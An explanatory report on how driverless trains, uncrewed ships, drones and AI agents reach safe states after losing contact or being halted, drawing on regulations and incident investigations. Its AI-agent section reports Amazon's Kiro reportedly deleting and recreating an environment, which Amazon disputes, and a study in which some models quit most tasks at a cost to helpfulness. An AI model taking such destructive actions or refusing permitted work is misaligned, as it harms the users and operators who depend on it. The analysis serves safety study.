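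The problem recurred in July 2019, 16 months after Lewisham, when a train with 500 to 600 people on board became stranded in west London. RAIB's *Passengers self-detraining at North Pole Junction* describes how around 30 of them got out onto live track. A controlled evacuation began only after more than an hour and a half. RAIB's *Summary of learning* (2020) concluded that staff need help to recognise that a stranded train on a busy urban railway will quickly become a safety incident.

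A driverless line would face the same problem with fewer people on the spot. At Lewisham, the driver of the second train reported the first passenger on the track, which led to the power being switched off within about three minutes. The driver then placed a bar across the rails to keep the current off. On a GoA 4 train, cameras and door sensors would have to raise that alarm, and the control centre would have to calm the passengers over a loudspeaker. If the control centre couldn't restart the train remotely, staff would have to reach it on foot, and controllers might first have to switch off the train's power to make the track safe for them.

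## Who takes over when a ship without a crew loses contact with shore?

If an uncrewed ship loses contact with shore, its own systems have to bring it to a safe state, although a human master remains responsible for the ship. A control centre can send staff along the track to a driverless train it cannot restart, but reaching a ship takes a boat or a helicopter, and the ship may have moved by the time anyone arrives.

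### Why a ship has no roadside

Unlike a parked car, a ship without power drifts with the wind and current unless it is anchored or tied up. An anchor works only where the water is shallow enough and the seabed can hold it.

Ships also take a long time to stop. Suppose a cargo ship is travelling at 12 knots (about 22 km/h) and slows by 0.02 m/s² when its engine runs astern. It needs about 950 m and five minutes to stop. A car braking at 4 m/s² from the same speed would stop in about 5 m. If the ship's engine has failed, only water resistance slows it, and that weakens as the ship loses speed.

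Once the ship has stopped, the time left before it drifts into danger is roughly

*t* = *d* / *u*,

where *d* is the distance to the nearest hazard in the direction of drift and *u* is the drift speed. A ship drifting at 1 knot (one nautical mile an hour) towards a reef two nautical miles away has about two hours. A drifting ship may therefore be in a safe state now and out of it by the evening, without any further fault.

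A ship that has lost contact could also collide with other ships, and the international collision regulations of 1972 still apply to it. They require every vessel to keep a lookout at all times. Other ships must keep clear of a vessel "not under command", meaning one that exceptional circumstances have left unable to manoeuvre as the rules require. A ship that has lost only its radio connection probably does not qualify, because its engine and rudder still work, so it must still give way to other ships even though nobody ashore can steer it.

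### What the IMO code requires

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect on 1 July 2026. It is voluntary, so nearly all of its provisions use "should". It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026), and IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ones as far as practicable.

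Binding rules are some years away. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) gives July 2030 as the latest expected date for adopting a mandatory code and January 2032 for its entry into force. DNV is a Norwegian classification society, a body that sets technical rules for ships and checks that they comply. Its *IMO MSC 111* (2026) describes 2032 as only the earliest date and reports that IMO may have to revisit it. Governments will collect operating data in the meantime, but IMO can adopt the code before they finish.

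The code distinguishes the ship from its parts. Each autonomous or remotely operated system has an operational design domain (ODD), as an automated car does. The ship as a whole has an "operational envelope", which describes what it can do and under what limits. A fault can then lead to several conditions:

| Condition | What has happened | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded state | One system has left its ODD, but the ship is still within its envelope | The voyage can continue |
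| Fallback state | The ship cannot stay within its envelope | The ship carries out a predefined, testable response |
| Beyond any fallback state | The predefined responses are not enough | People or systems activate a contingency plan |

A fallback state is IMO's counterpart to the minimal risk condition, but the ship need not be stationary. In its chapter on system design, IMO uses the term for continuing to operate at a reduced level of performance, which SAE International's "stable, stopped condition" would exclude. The difference makes sense because a ship moving slowly under control at sea is often safer than one lying still.

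Unlike J3016, the code also limits the remaining risk. Being in a fallback state should not result in an "intolerable risk". This limit is weak because IMO defines intolerable risk as risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable, so the ship's owner and the approving government decide what is tolerable.

Another clause may prove too strict. Under it, the response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (Spain, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom and IACS, February 2026), a marked-up draft, qualified this with "as far as practicable", but the adopted text does not. The omission matters little while the code is voluntary. If the binding version also omits those words, a ship that entered the best state it could reach and still damaged a jetty could be in breach.

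Depending on the risk assessment, a ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time. Holding position and sailing to a sheltered bay are not independent of each other, because both need propulsion and one engine failure could rule out both. Anchoring does not need the engine, and IMO recommends that the anchor work by remote or automatic command during a fallback. The ship's emergency towing gear should also work without a crew if nobody could deploy it quickly by other means.

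### The master and the remote operations centre

Every ship under the code has a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times, whatever the degree of automation. The master may work from a remote operations centre ashore, but must be on the ship if anyone else is aboard. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment. A new master needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

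Older rules assumed that somebody was on the bridge. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, 2020), written at DNV's predecessor for the European Maritime Safety Agency, identified four regulations, including the lookout rule, that were obstacles to leaving a bridge empty for part of a voyage. The IMO now accepts that remote operators may keep a safe watch from shore, and they should be at least as well qualified as the international convention on seafarers' training requires.

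The centre needs its own certificate for each ship it operates. Only one location may control a ship at a time, and displays on board and ashore must show which one. A failure at the centre should not put the ship in an unsafe state, and another centre or control station should be able to take over safely during an emergency. If that takeover works, losing contact with one centre need not trigger a fallback.

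The code does not limit how many ships a centre can handle, though adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a new review. When a centre handles several ships, one fault ashore could cut off several at once, much as one power cut overloaded Waymo's remote staff. Operators should receive an alarm whenever an abnormal situation affects more than one ship.

IMO expects remote operators to be always "able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions, and the master to have the means to intervene. When contact is lost completely, a master ashore remains responsible for the ship but can neither take over nor intervene. The ship's systems must then carry out the fallback response, as a Level 4 car's systems do. The master can still telephone the coastguard, warn nearby traffic through the local vessel traffic service and order a tug.

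Much of the master's influence therefore has to come before the failure. The navigation system should not use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval. On a strict reading, a ship that had lost contact could not divert to an anchorage, because nobody could approve the change. The practical solution is for the master to approve diversions as part of the plan before departure.

### What counts as losing contact

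The connection should keep its full capacity after any single failure. If capacity falls for some other reason, the most important data should get through first. The ship and the centre should both monitor the connection and act when it degrades, including by entering a fallback state "when necessary".

Because of those two words, the response depends on how the ship was operating. If an operator ashore was steering, losing contact leaves the ship without a navigator, and it has to fall back at once. If the ship was navigating by itself and can stay within its envelope without supervision, the loss may be only a degraded state. An owner has some incentive to argue that it is only a degraded state, since the ship then keeps to its schedule. But the IMO cautions that operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations.

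The rule is stricter when an attack may have caused the loss of contact, because the first command after contact resumes could come from the attacker. A ship that loses communication after a security incident should enter a fallback state and stay there until secure communication returns. If intruders have compromised the operations centre, a separate mechanism should disconnect the centre from the ship. The ship then enters a fallback state or accepts control from elsewhere, and reconnects to the centre only after someone has confirmed that the centre is secure.

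IMO does not specify how long a ship may wait before it treats the connection as lost. The ship's owner sets that limit, subject to government approval, while on European railways whoever runs the track sets the equivalent limit. The conditions for leaving a fallback state must also be set in advance, but except in its security rules, IMO's code does not specify who decides that they have been met.

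### Choosing among several end states

Classification societies were already using the term "minimal risk condition" for ships when IMO settled on "fallback state". Øie calls it a "minimum risk condition" and describes it as a "safe(r)" state, acknowledging that some risk remains. He recommends that a ship always be able to reach at least one such condition if there is a significant equipment failure, an outside hazard, or an operator who does not respond within a set time. The system that takes the ship there should be separate from the main navigation system. An operator who distrusts what the automation is doing should also be able to order the ship into the condition.

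The best condition depends on where the ship is and what still works. The table below lists the usual candidates for a cargo ship, with a last resort at the bottom.

| End state | What the ship needs | Where it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and keep navigating | Propulsion, steering, sensors and a working navigation system | Narrow or crowded water |
| Hold position | Thrusters or engines, and an accurate position | Strong currents and busy traffic lanes |
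| Anchor | Working anchor gear, moderate depth and a firm seabed | Deep water, traffic lanes and places with seabed cables |
| Go to a safe area | Everything needed to keep navigating, for longer | Far from shelter, or with damage that is getting worse |
| Drift and wait for a tow | Backup power for lights and radio | Close to shore |

No single sequence suits every ship. IMO asks that the record attached to each ship's safety certificate include the sequence, if there is one, and any differences between phases of the voyage. A surveyor can then test the ship against the written sequence.

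Two surveyors might not demand the same thing. Vogler, Sames and colleagues, who work at DNV, report that case-by-case approval of autonomous ships has produced inconsistent interpretations of what safety requires. DNV responded with class notations, in effect since January 2025, that certify a ship's autonomous or remote functions. According to DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*, ships that hold these notations should be able to respond to abnormal events, but DNV still tailors much of the assessment to each project because designs are so new.

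### One lost connection in three places

DNV used a fleet of three identical uncrewed cargo ships, supervised from shore, to test a risk assessment method. Suppose one such ship sails from a harbour, through a busy strait and into the open sea, with its master in the operations centre. At some point the connection fails, but the engine, steering, sensors and navigation system keep working. The distances and times below are invented.

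**In the harbour**, the ship is moving at 4 knots in a channel, 150 m from a quay wall. Its system stops it and holds position with the thrusters, because if it kept going it would meet ferries and pilot boats whose crews expect an answer on the radio. The master telephones the port, which keeps other traffic away and sends a tug. If the thrusters fail as well, the ship drops its anchor, even though that may block the channel for a few hours.

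**In the strait**, holding position would be dangerous because the ships behind need a kilometre or more to stop. Anchoring there is little better, and under the collision regulations, ships must avoid anchoring in a traffic separation scheme as far as practicable. The ship therefore slows moderately, stays in its lane and continues to a waiting area that the master approved before departure, where it anchors. The master warns the vessel traffic service, whose staff tell other ships what to expect. If the engine fails on the way, the ship has to anchor in or beside the lane.

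**In the open sea**, the ship has time to wait for the connection to return, so it slows down and keeps a heading that limits its rolling. If the engine fails, the ship drifts, because the water is too deep to anchor. It shows the lights of a vessel not under command and waits for the tow that the master has ordered.

The next table adds the engine failure and compares how long the drifting ship takes to reach danger with how long a tug takes to reach the ship.

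| Place | Distance to danger | Drift speed | Time to danger | Tug arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 150 m | 0.5 knots | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Strait | 1 nautical mile | 2 knots | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Open sea | 60 nautical miles | 1 knot | 60 hours | 12 hours |

The strait is the worst place for this ship to lose its engine, although the open sea is much further from help. A tug would arrive in time in the harbour or at sea, but in the strait the ship would run aground an hour before the tug reached it, so its safety there depends on the anchor. An owner who could not show that the anchor would hold might have to hire an escort tug or put a crew aboard for that part of the voyage.

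The example also assumes that the ship can navigate by itself. A ship that only a person ashore can steer could not continue to the waiting area and would have to stop in the lane. The rule that Brettin and colleagues proposed for remotely operated cars would, if applied to ships, keep purely remote-controlled vessels out of any strait where stopping is unacceptable.

### Ships with a few people aboard

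Projects are moving towards uncrewed operation in steps. DNV lists the ship *Yara Birkeland* among the projects it has worked on, but does not describe how the ship would reach a safe state after a failure. According to DNV, in June 2024 it gave approval in principle to Kongsberg Maritime's "Chief to Shore", which moves one key role from the ship to a control centre on land. Approval in principle covers a concept, so it does not show how the arrangement performs when the connection fails.

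Losing contact is a smaller problem for a ship with people aboard, because the IMO code requires the master to be there too, and the master can take over directly. The crew must still be able to manage without the expert ashore until the connection returns, which limits how far an owner can cut the skills on board.

A small crew aboard can still fail to respond to an alarm. Øie studied designs in which qualified operators stay aboard but may leave the bridge empty, relying on a portable alarm. In a two-day workshop, industry experts identified ways this could go wrong: the alarm's battery may run out, the operator may be inside a tank and slow to get out, or the operator may have seen the automation handle problems so often that they don't bother to come. If the only other operator is asleep or ill, nobody takes over. These are expert judgements about designs on paper, so they do not show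 how often each failure would occur.

One of Øie's remedies is to time the alarm according to how far the operator is from the bridge. Suppose an operator needs four minutes to get there and two more to understand the situation. The alarm must then sound at least six minutes before the operator has to make a decision, and at 12 knots the ship covers about 2.2 km in that time. A driver, who is already at the controls, gets at least ten seconds under UN Regulation 157.

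## What does a drone do when its pilot loses contact?

A drone that loses contact with its pilot normally follows a plan loaded before take-off. It waits briefly for the connection to return, then flies home, diverts to another landing place or comes down where it is. The remote pilot remains responsible for the flight but can barely influence it until contact returns, so the pilot has to carry out most of the fallback duty before take-off.

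### Why an aircraft cannot halt

A ship that loses contact can often anchor or hold its position for hours. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving forward to stay in the air. A drone with rotors can hover, but hovering drains the battery, so it delays the decision by only some minutes. Either kind of drone can only keep flying or descend, and the energy left on board limits how long it can keep flying.

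That deadline can be minutes or days away. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes an electric racing prototype whose battery lasted at most eight minutes. It also mentions a 25 kg experimental aircraft that flew out of its operators' control in Latvia in May 2020 with enough fuel for 90 hours, or 6,300 km at about 70 km/h. The authorities closed the airspace around Riga's airport during the search, and the aircraft turned up in a tree 13 days after it took off.

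### The lost-link sequence

Engineers call the loss of the command and control connection a lost link. The aircraft has to detect this itself because the ground station can no longer reach it. Messages normally arrive at regular intervals, and the aircraft's software starts a timer when they stop.

Most interruptions are short, so the aircraft waits before it reacts. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, counts a link as lost only when an interruption has outlasted a set decision time, which should suit the airspace and the conditions. During the wait, the aircraft may hold its course, circle, or climb to get a clearer line to the antenna. A longer wait avoids reacting to brief interruptions but lets the aircraft travel further without contact. A drone flying at 20 m/s covers 600 m in 30 seconds. ICAO's standards are mainly for large remotely piloted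 aircraft on international flights, not for small delivery drones, but the same trade-off applies to both, and to trains whose radio goes silent.

If the link does not return, the drone starts its programmed route. Small drones usually climb to a preset height, fly straight back to the take-off point and land. Larger ones may fly first to a holding point and then to an airfield the operator has chosen. The operator ranks the options in advance, much as a shipowner does.

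Flying home works only if the drone has enough energy left. Suppose a drone is 10 km from home, flies at 20 m/s and has 12 minutes of battery left. In still air it gets back in a little over eight minutes. Against a headwind of 8 m/s it needs nearly 14, so it comes down about 1.4 km short. The plan therefore needs a point beyond which the drone diverts to somewhere closer.

Meanwhile, the pilot tells air traffic control that the link is lost and which route the drone should take. In the United States, a drone with a transponder can also broadcast the code 7400, which means lost link. Controllers normally direct a drone through its pilot, so without the link they can only move other aircraft out of its way.

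A safe response to lost contact depends on the drone following its plan. In August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes after take-off from a base in Maryland. The aircraft should have returned to the base, but FlightGlobal reported that it flew 32 km in the wrong direction and entered restricted airspace around Washington. The operator regained control by switching to another ground station, and the Navy blamed a software anomaly.

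Controllers also need to know that the drone is still flying. In 2017, a US Army Shadow drone lost its connection soon after launch in Arizona. According to Stars and Stripes, the Army searched the area, found nothing and concluded that the aircraft had probably disintegrated nearby. It had in fact flown on, outside the Army's control, for about 630 miles (1,000 km).

### A plan for every phase of flight

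Like the master of an uncrewed ship, the remote pilot has to plan any diversion before departure. The pilot has to choose the heights, holding points and landing places, check that they are usable, load them into the aircraft and give air traffic control the information it needs. Similarly, ICAO's rules of the air require an operator who wants to fly a remotely piloted aircraft into another country to describe in the request for permission what will happen if the control link fails.

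A single lost-link plan may not suit every phase of a flight. In September 2020, a US Air Force MQ-9A Reaper lost its satellite link while slowing down on a runway in Kuwait, after another crew had tried to launch a second Reaper on the same radio frequency. The aircraft's built-in lost-link procedure then commanded full engine power and a takeoff. The Reaper left the runway and suffered catastrophic damage, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command, which investigated. Climbing is sensible when an aircraft loses its link in the air, but this one was already safely on the ground.

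Planning matters most when the pilot cannot see the drone and so cannot warn the people beneath it. In the United States, such flights still need individual approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a general rule for them, Part 108, in August 2025 and has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs had been reviewing the text since July.

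Under a disputed part of the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to give way to drones, except when using an airport or flying over the most densely populated areas. A drone that has lost its link can no longer get traffic warnings from its pilot, so it has to detect other aircraft's broadcasts with its own equipment. The crew of an aircraft that is not broadcasting may have to spot the drone by eye. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January.

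### How the European risk method divides the airspace

In Europe, an operator planning a riskier flight normally has to work out beforehand where the drone could come down. The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, develops. The current version is JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024). *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), guidance on the EU's drone rules from its aviation agency, EASA, divides the method into ten steps. In the second, the operator rates the risk to people on the ground from 1 to 10, based on the drone's size, its top speed and the population density of the area where it might fly or fall.

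That area has three parts:

| State of the flight | Where the drone may be | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Flight geography, the space for the planned flight | Follows standard procedures |
| Abnormal | Contingency volume, a margin around the flight geography | Uses contingency procedures to bring the drone back |
| Out of control | Above or in the ground risk buffer, a strip of ground outside both | Uses emergency procedures to limit the damage |

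The flight geography and the contingency volume make up the operational volume. The Finnish regulator Traficom says the operator should allow for navigation errors, map errors and system delays when sizing it. Britain uses a version of the same method. Its regulator, the CAA, asks applicants for the coordinates and vertical limits of these volumes and for the calculation behind the buffer.

Crews use contingency procedures to recover the flight in an abnormal situation. Under the British definition, which Dronedesk reproduces, a situation is abnormal when the flight can't continue under standard procedures but nobody outside the operation is in immediate danger. Emergency procedures begin when the crew has lost control of the operation. Saving the aircraft no longer matters much at that point, and the crew may cut the drone's motors, warn air traffic control and call the emergency services.

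A lost link is a contingency if the drone turns for home as programmed, but it becomes an emergency if the drone keeps flying towards the edge of the contingency volume. The route home must also lie inside the operational volume, so the drone should not cut across a village that the operator left out of the assessment.

### Flight termination and the size of the buffer

The last emergency measure is flight termination, a deliberate crash in a place where it should do little harm. An onboard system cuts the motors or releases a parachute, on command or automatically when the drone crosses a boundary. Like the last-resort stop in a car, flight termination is not meant to reach a good end state, but unlike that stop, it usually wrecks the vehicle.

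If a drone has no working termination system, someone else may have to bring it down. In September 2009, the US Air Force lost control of an armed Reaper that was heading out of Afghan airspace. U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009) records that a crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote part of northern Afghanistan, where it hit a mountainside, and that no civilian injuries were reported.

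Termination is acceptable only if the ground below is clear, and the buffer has to be wide enough to make that likely. If a drone flies at speed *v* and height *h*, and its motors stop after a delay *t*, then without air resistance or wind it lands at a distance

*d* = *v* × (*t* + √(2*h*/*g*)),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 20 m/s and 120 m, a three-second delay takes the drone 60 m further. The fall lasts 4.9 seconds and adds 99 m, for a total of 159 m.

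The European method has a simpler option, the 1:1 rule, which makes the buffer as wide as the drone's height above the ground. The next table compares the two.

| Speed | Height | Delay | Distance during delay | Distance during fall | Total | 1:1 buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 120 m | 3 s | 60 m | 99 m | 159 m | 120 m |
| 20 m/s | 120 m | 0.5 s | 10 m | 99 m | 109 m | 120 m |
| 10 m/s | 120 m | 3 s | 30 m | 49 m | 79 m | 120 m |
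| 20 m/s | 30 m | 3 s | 60 m | 49 m | 109 m | 30 m |

In the first case, the 1:1 buffer covers the fall but not the fall and the delay together. It is least adequate for a drone that flies low and fast, as in the last row, where it does not cover even the fall. An operator can keep a 1:1 buffer adequate by allowing for the delay in the contingency volume and triggering the termination before the drone reaches the volume's outer edge. An automatic trigger also helps, because it removes most of the delay.

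Air resistance reduces the horizontal distance a drone travels as it falls, while a tailwind increases it. A parachute softens the impact but can let the wind carry the drone much further. If a drone descends at 5 m/s from 120 m in a wind of 8 m/s, it takes 24 seconds to land and drifts 192 m. With the three-second delay, the buffer would have to be about 250 m wide, and a wider buffer may include more houses.

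### The Alauda Airspeeder, July 2019

On 4 July 2019, an Australian company demonstrated the Airspeeder, a 95 kg drone 3 m long, to about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. About 65 seconds after take-off, the pilot realised that it had stopped responding and told the colleague beside him, who tried the kill switch without effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 ft, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran down, it fell into a field 40 m from occupied houses. Nobody was hurt.

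The drone had no satellite positioning, so it could not fly home. It was designed to level itself and keep its last throttle setting if it lost its link, which gave the pilot time to reconnect. That setting happened to be high enough to make it climb. The company's safety documents listed "return to home" as one of the responses to a fly-away, although the aircraft had no such function.

Everything then depended on the kill switch, which needed its own battery, an intact circuit on board and a radio signal from a laptop on the ground. Train brakes, by contrast, come on when their supply fails. The AAIB points out that the company could have wired the switch so that its failure cut the motors. The radio link to the switch was also one-way, so nobody could tell during the flight whether it still worked. The company had checked the site for weak signals on the control frequency but not on the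 kill switch's.

The investigators could not establish why the control link failed, but they thought radio interference or a fault in the onboard control system was likely. The kill switch worked in later tests, after they reattached two parts that had come off its circuit board, so its failure in the air is also unexplained. The company had taken the box containing both systems from another Airspeeder, which had made a hard landing the day before, and had not inspected the box closely before reusing it.

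The investigators thought it would have been safer for the motors to stop automatically as soon as the link failed. With that design, a brief radio gap would destroy a sound aircraft, and the company had chosen to let the aircraft fly on instead. But with a large public event and a town nearby, a crash on the cleared airfield was better than a fly-away.

Even a working switch might not have stopped the drone in time. The regulator and the company had calculated that the drone, at its permitted limits of 11 m/s and a height of 20 m, would land within 22 m of where its motors stopped. They did not allow for reaction time, and each second of delay would have added 11 m. At 11 m/s, the colleague would have had 2.1 seconds to stop the motors and keep the crash inside the 45 m safety zone, and 4.8 seconds to keep it short of the viewing platform. But the drone reached 25 m/s during the display.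 At that speed, it would have landed beyond the safety zone even if the motors had stopped instantly, and the colleague would have had about one second to keep it short of the platform.

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had approved the flight the day before without inspecting the aircraft. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch recommended that the CAA examine unfamiliar drones before approving their flights and set a minimum standard for their safety systems.

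### Two Global Hawks

A lost link may be the first sign of a fault that also disables systems the drone's fallback depends on. In August 2011, controllers in California lost all their data links with a Global Hawk, a large US Air Force drone, over Afghanistan. Radar showed that it flew on before it went out of control and fell from 51,000 ft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash* reports that investigators found no clear cause, but that a partly detached connector had contributed by cutting power to some of the flight controls. The aircraft went out of control within a minute of that power failure, according to UAS Vision's *Electrical Failure Caused Global Hawk Crash in Afghanistan*. It could no longer steer, so a programmed route could not have saved it.

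A partial loss of the link can cause a different problem. On 6 August 2021, the workstation of a pilot flying another Global Hawk near Grand Forks, North Dakota, froze. According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED*, the aircraft turned back towards its base on a programmed route, as intended. For it to descend on schedule, the pilot had to cut the remaining ground connection before the aircraft reached the start of the approach. The pilot did so too late, and the aircraft began its missed-landing route.

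A second pilot and an instructor then reconnected to the aircraft. The pilot changed its altitude instead of giving it a new route, which left it about 4,000 ft too high for the final approach. Neither noticed the error or knew that the aircraft needed a new route after passing the same point a second time. It overshot the base and crashed in a field 6.8 miles (11 km) from the runway, without injuring anyone.

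The investigators mostly blamed the second pilot and the instructor, and treated the frozen workstation and the late disconnection as significant contributing factors. The first part of the fallback needed no pilot, but the descent required timely action from the pilot whose workstation had just failed. The aircraft could have started descending by itself if it had checked whether its pilot could still command it, and not just whether a connection existed. The second pilot also had to join a fallback already under way, and needed to know which step the aircraft had reached and what it would do next.

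## Why can an AI agent not simply stop?

Halting an AI agent prevents further actions but does not reverse the ones it has already taken. A computer can end an agent's program at any moment because the agent, unlike a drone that loses its pilot, has no height or speed to deal with. But a halted agent can leave other people's systems in a bad state, for example with a payment that has no matching order or a website that no longer accepts customers.

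### Four ways a halt can do harm

Stopping some tasks halfway leaves a system in an unsafe state. If an agent replaces a faulty server by deleting it and building a new one, stopping between the two steps leaves no server. GeekWire, summarising a Financial Times report, described a similar case in December 2025. Engineers had reportedly allowed Amazon's coding tool Kiro to make changes, and it opted to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon disputes that AI was the cause, blaming misconfigured access controls, and says the event affected one cost-reporting service in one region. On either account, halting Kiro after the deletion would not have ended the outage, because someone still had to rebuild the environment.

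A halt can also leave the outcome of a request unknown. Suppose an agent asks a bank to pay an invoice and halts before the reply arrives. The bank may have paid the invoice, rejected the request, or never received it. Whoever takes over has to find out which, because resending the request could pay the supplier twice and doing nothing could leave the supplier unpaid.

Even the model's own output continues after the stop order. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, aborted 18 requests on vLLM, a program that many companies use to run language models. The server had already queued 170 tokens (short pieces of text) for delivery, so the receiving programs still got them after the work was out of date. That is about nine tokens per request, which could be the end of a command. The researchers then made the server check each piece of output just before delivery and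 discard it if the work is out of date. This keeps outdated output from leaving the server, but it cannot recall a payment request that has already reached the bank.

A halt may do more harm the longer it lasts, as with a car stopped in a traffic lane. Agents often lock something before changing it, so that nobody else can change it too. If an agent halts while it holds the lock, everyone else has to wait until a person or a timer releases it. A halted program can also be harder to notice than a stopped car, which other drivers have to go around. Suppose an online shop takes 40 orders an hour around the clock, and an agent closes it for maintenance at 2 am and then halts. If staff notice at 9 am and reopen the shop, it has lost 280 orders. If an alarm wakes somebody who reopens it within 15 minutes, it loses at most ten.

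Finally, other people or programs may already be relying on a partial result. If an agent halts halfway through publishing a new price list, old and new prices remain side by side, and a customer's purchasing software may order from the list before anybody corrects it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, lists a partly completed purchase among the things that outlast a session. It says each such commitment should remain traceable to the record that authorised it. Without that link, the person who takes over cannot tell what the agent promised, or to whom. Across 435 works, the survey found more research on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from mistakes. It calls rollback, a return to an earlier state, the rarest capability.

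### Moving a customer database

All four kinds of harm can occur in a single routine job. Suppose a shop asks an agent to move its customer database, and the website that uses it, to a new hosting company. The agent works in five steps:

1. It makes the old site read-only, so that the records do not change during the copying.
2. It copies the records to the new host.
3. It switches the web address, so that visitors reach the new site.
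4. It cancels the old host, which deletes the old database.
5. It emails customers to say that they need to log in again.

| Last step completed | What a halt leaves behind | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | The old site, working normally | None |
| 1. Old site read-only | A shop where customers can look but not order | Grows until somebody reopens the site |
| 2. Records copied | The same closed shop, and a second copy of the customers' data | As above, and the copy goes out of date once the old site reopens |
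| 3. Address switched | A working new site and an intact old database | Small: two hosting bills and some puzzled customers |
| 4. Old host cancelled | A working new site and no original | Small if the copy is complete, possibly permanent loss if it is not |
| 5. Customers emailed | A finished move | None |

Stopping after the address switch does much less harm than stopping after the first step, even though the agent has changed more by then. The shop is open again and the original records still exist, so staff can take their time. But finishing the move will be easier than undoing it, because any new orders exist only on the new host.

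Cancelling the old host is different because the cancellation itself does the damage. If the copy lacks the last year's orders, halting the agent one second after the cancellation does not save them, whereas halting it just before would let somebody check the copy. If the connection drops during the cancellation, the agent may be unable to determine whether the old database still exists, and staff should find out before they rely on it as a backup.

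Stopping an agent partway through a step can cause more problems than stopping it between steps. If the agent stops after emailing 6,000 of 10,000 customers to explain why they can no longer log in, the other 4,000 get no explanation. Restarting the step sends the first 6,000 a second email, unless the agent kept a list of whom it had emailed.

Resuming after a halt is also dangerous, because steps that were correct when the agent planned them may be wrong by the time it resumes. Suppose the agent halts after copying the records, and staff reopen the old site at 9 am. By 3 pm, customers have placed 240 new orders there. If the agent then resumes its original plan, it switches visitors to a copy without those orders and cancels the old host, which deletes the only record of them.

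Agents do make mistakes of this kind. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes tests in which users interrupted agents partway through web tasks that made lasting changes, to add to the request, revise it or withdraw part of it. Across six strong models, even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile what they had already done with what the user now wanted. The updates generally improved the agents' success, though unevenly. The users were changing their instructions, not halting the agents, but anyone who restarts a halted agent also relies on its ability to check what has changed.

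### What happened when agents could quit

The best evidence in favour of stopping comes from an experiment in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, October 2025), which gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and medical records. The requests were well-meant but left out something important. For example, a user asks an agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery but doesn't give enough detail for the agent to be sure which person to let in.

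Each model was tested under three sets of instructions. The baseline did not mention quitting. The second added that the agent could quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it could not rule out harm from any of its possible next actions, or if it needed more information to act safely. Another language model simulated the tools' responses and gave each run separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

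Merely offering the option to quit had little effect on most models. The stricter instructions raised safety by 0.39 points on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness negligible, but the average combines two groups that behaved very differently. The group figures below for quitting and helpfulness are averages of the paper's scores for each model.

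| Models | Tasks quit under the strict instructions | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six proprietary | 40% | +0.64 | −0.10 |
| Six open-weight | 10% | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| All 12 | 25% | +0.39 | −0.03 |

The open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, seldom quit, so they lost little helpfulness. The proprietary models lost about three times the overall average. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell the most, from 1.177 to 0.866, about a quarter.

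The scoring also favoured quitting. An agent that rightly quit a risky, ambiguous task to ask for clarification could score 2 out of 3 for helpfulness, while most models averaged about 1 under the baseline instructions. This helps explain how Claude 4 Sonnet could quit 72% of its tasks and lose only 0.014 helpfulness points. The scoring is defensible, because a question is more useful than a transfer to the wrong account. But in nearly three-quarters of cases, the user would have a question to answer instead of a finished job. The tasks were deliberately hazardous, so agents would presumably quit less often in ordinary work.

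GPT-5, the newest of the 12 models, quit only 12% of the tasks and gained 0.33 points in safety. Its baseline safety score was much higher than the others', which suggests that quitting may add less as models get better at avoiding risky actions.

#### Quitting before acting or midway

An agent in this experiment could quit at any step, but the experiment mainly tests whether it quits before doing anything that matters. In one case that Bonagiri and colleagues describe in full, a user asks an agent to withdraw all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. The agent sends everything to the first address under the baseline instructions, but under the strict instructions it quits and asks which one to use. At that point it has only read the note, so there is nothing to undo.

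The safety score has no category for harm from unfinished work. An agent loses points for risky or destructive actions, and gets full marks if it takes none and quits to ask. Bonagiri and colleagues report how often each model quit, but not how much of the task it had done by then. Their results therefore support stopping before the first consequential action, but do not show whether stopping after it is safe.

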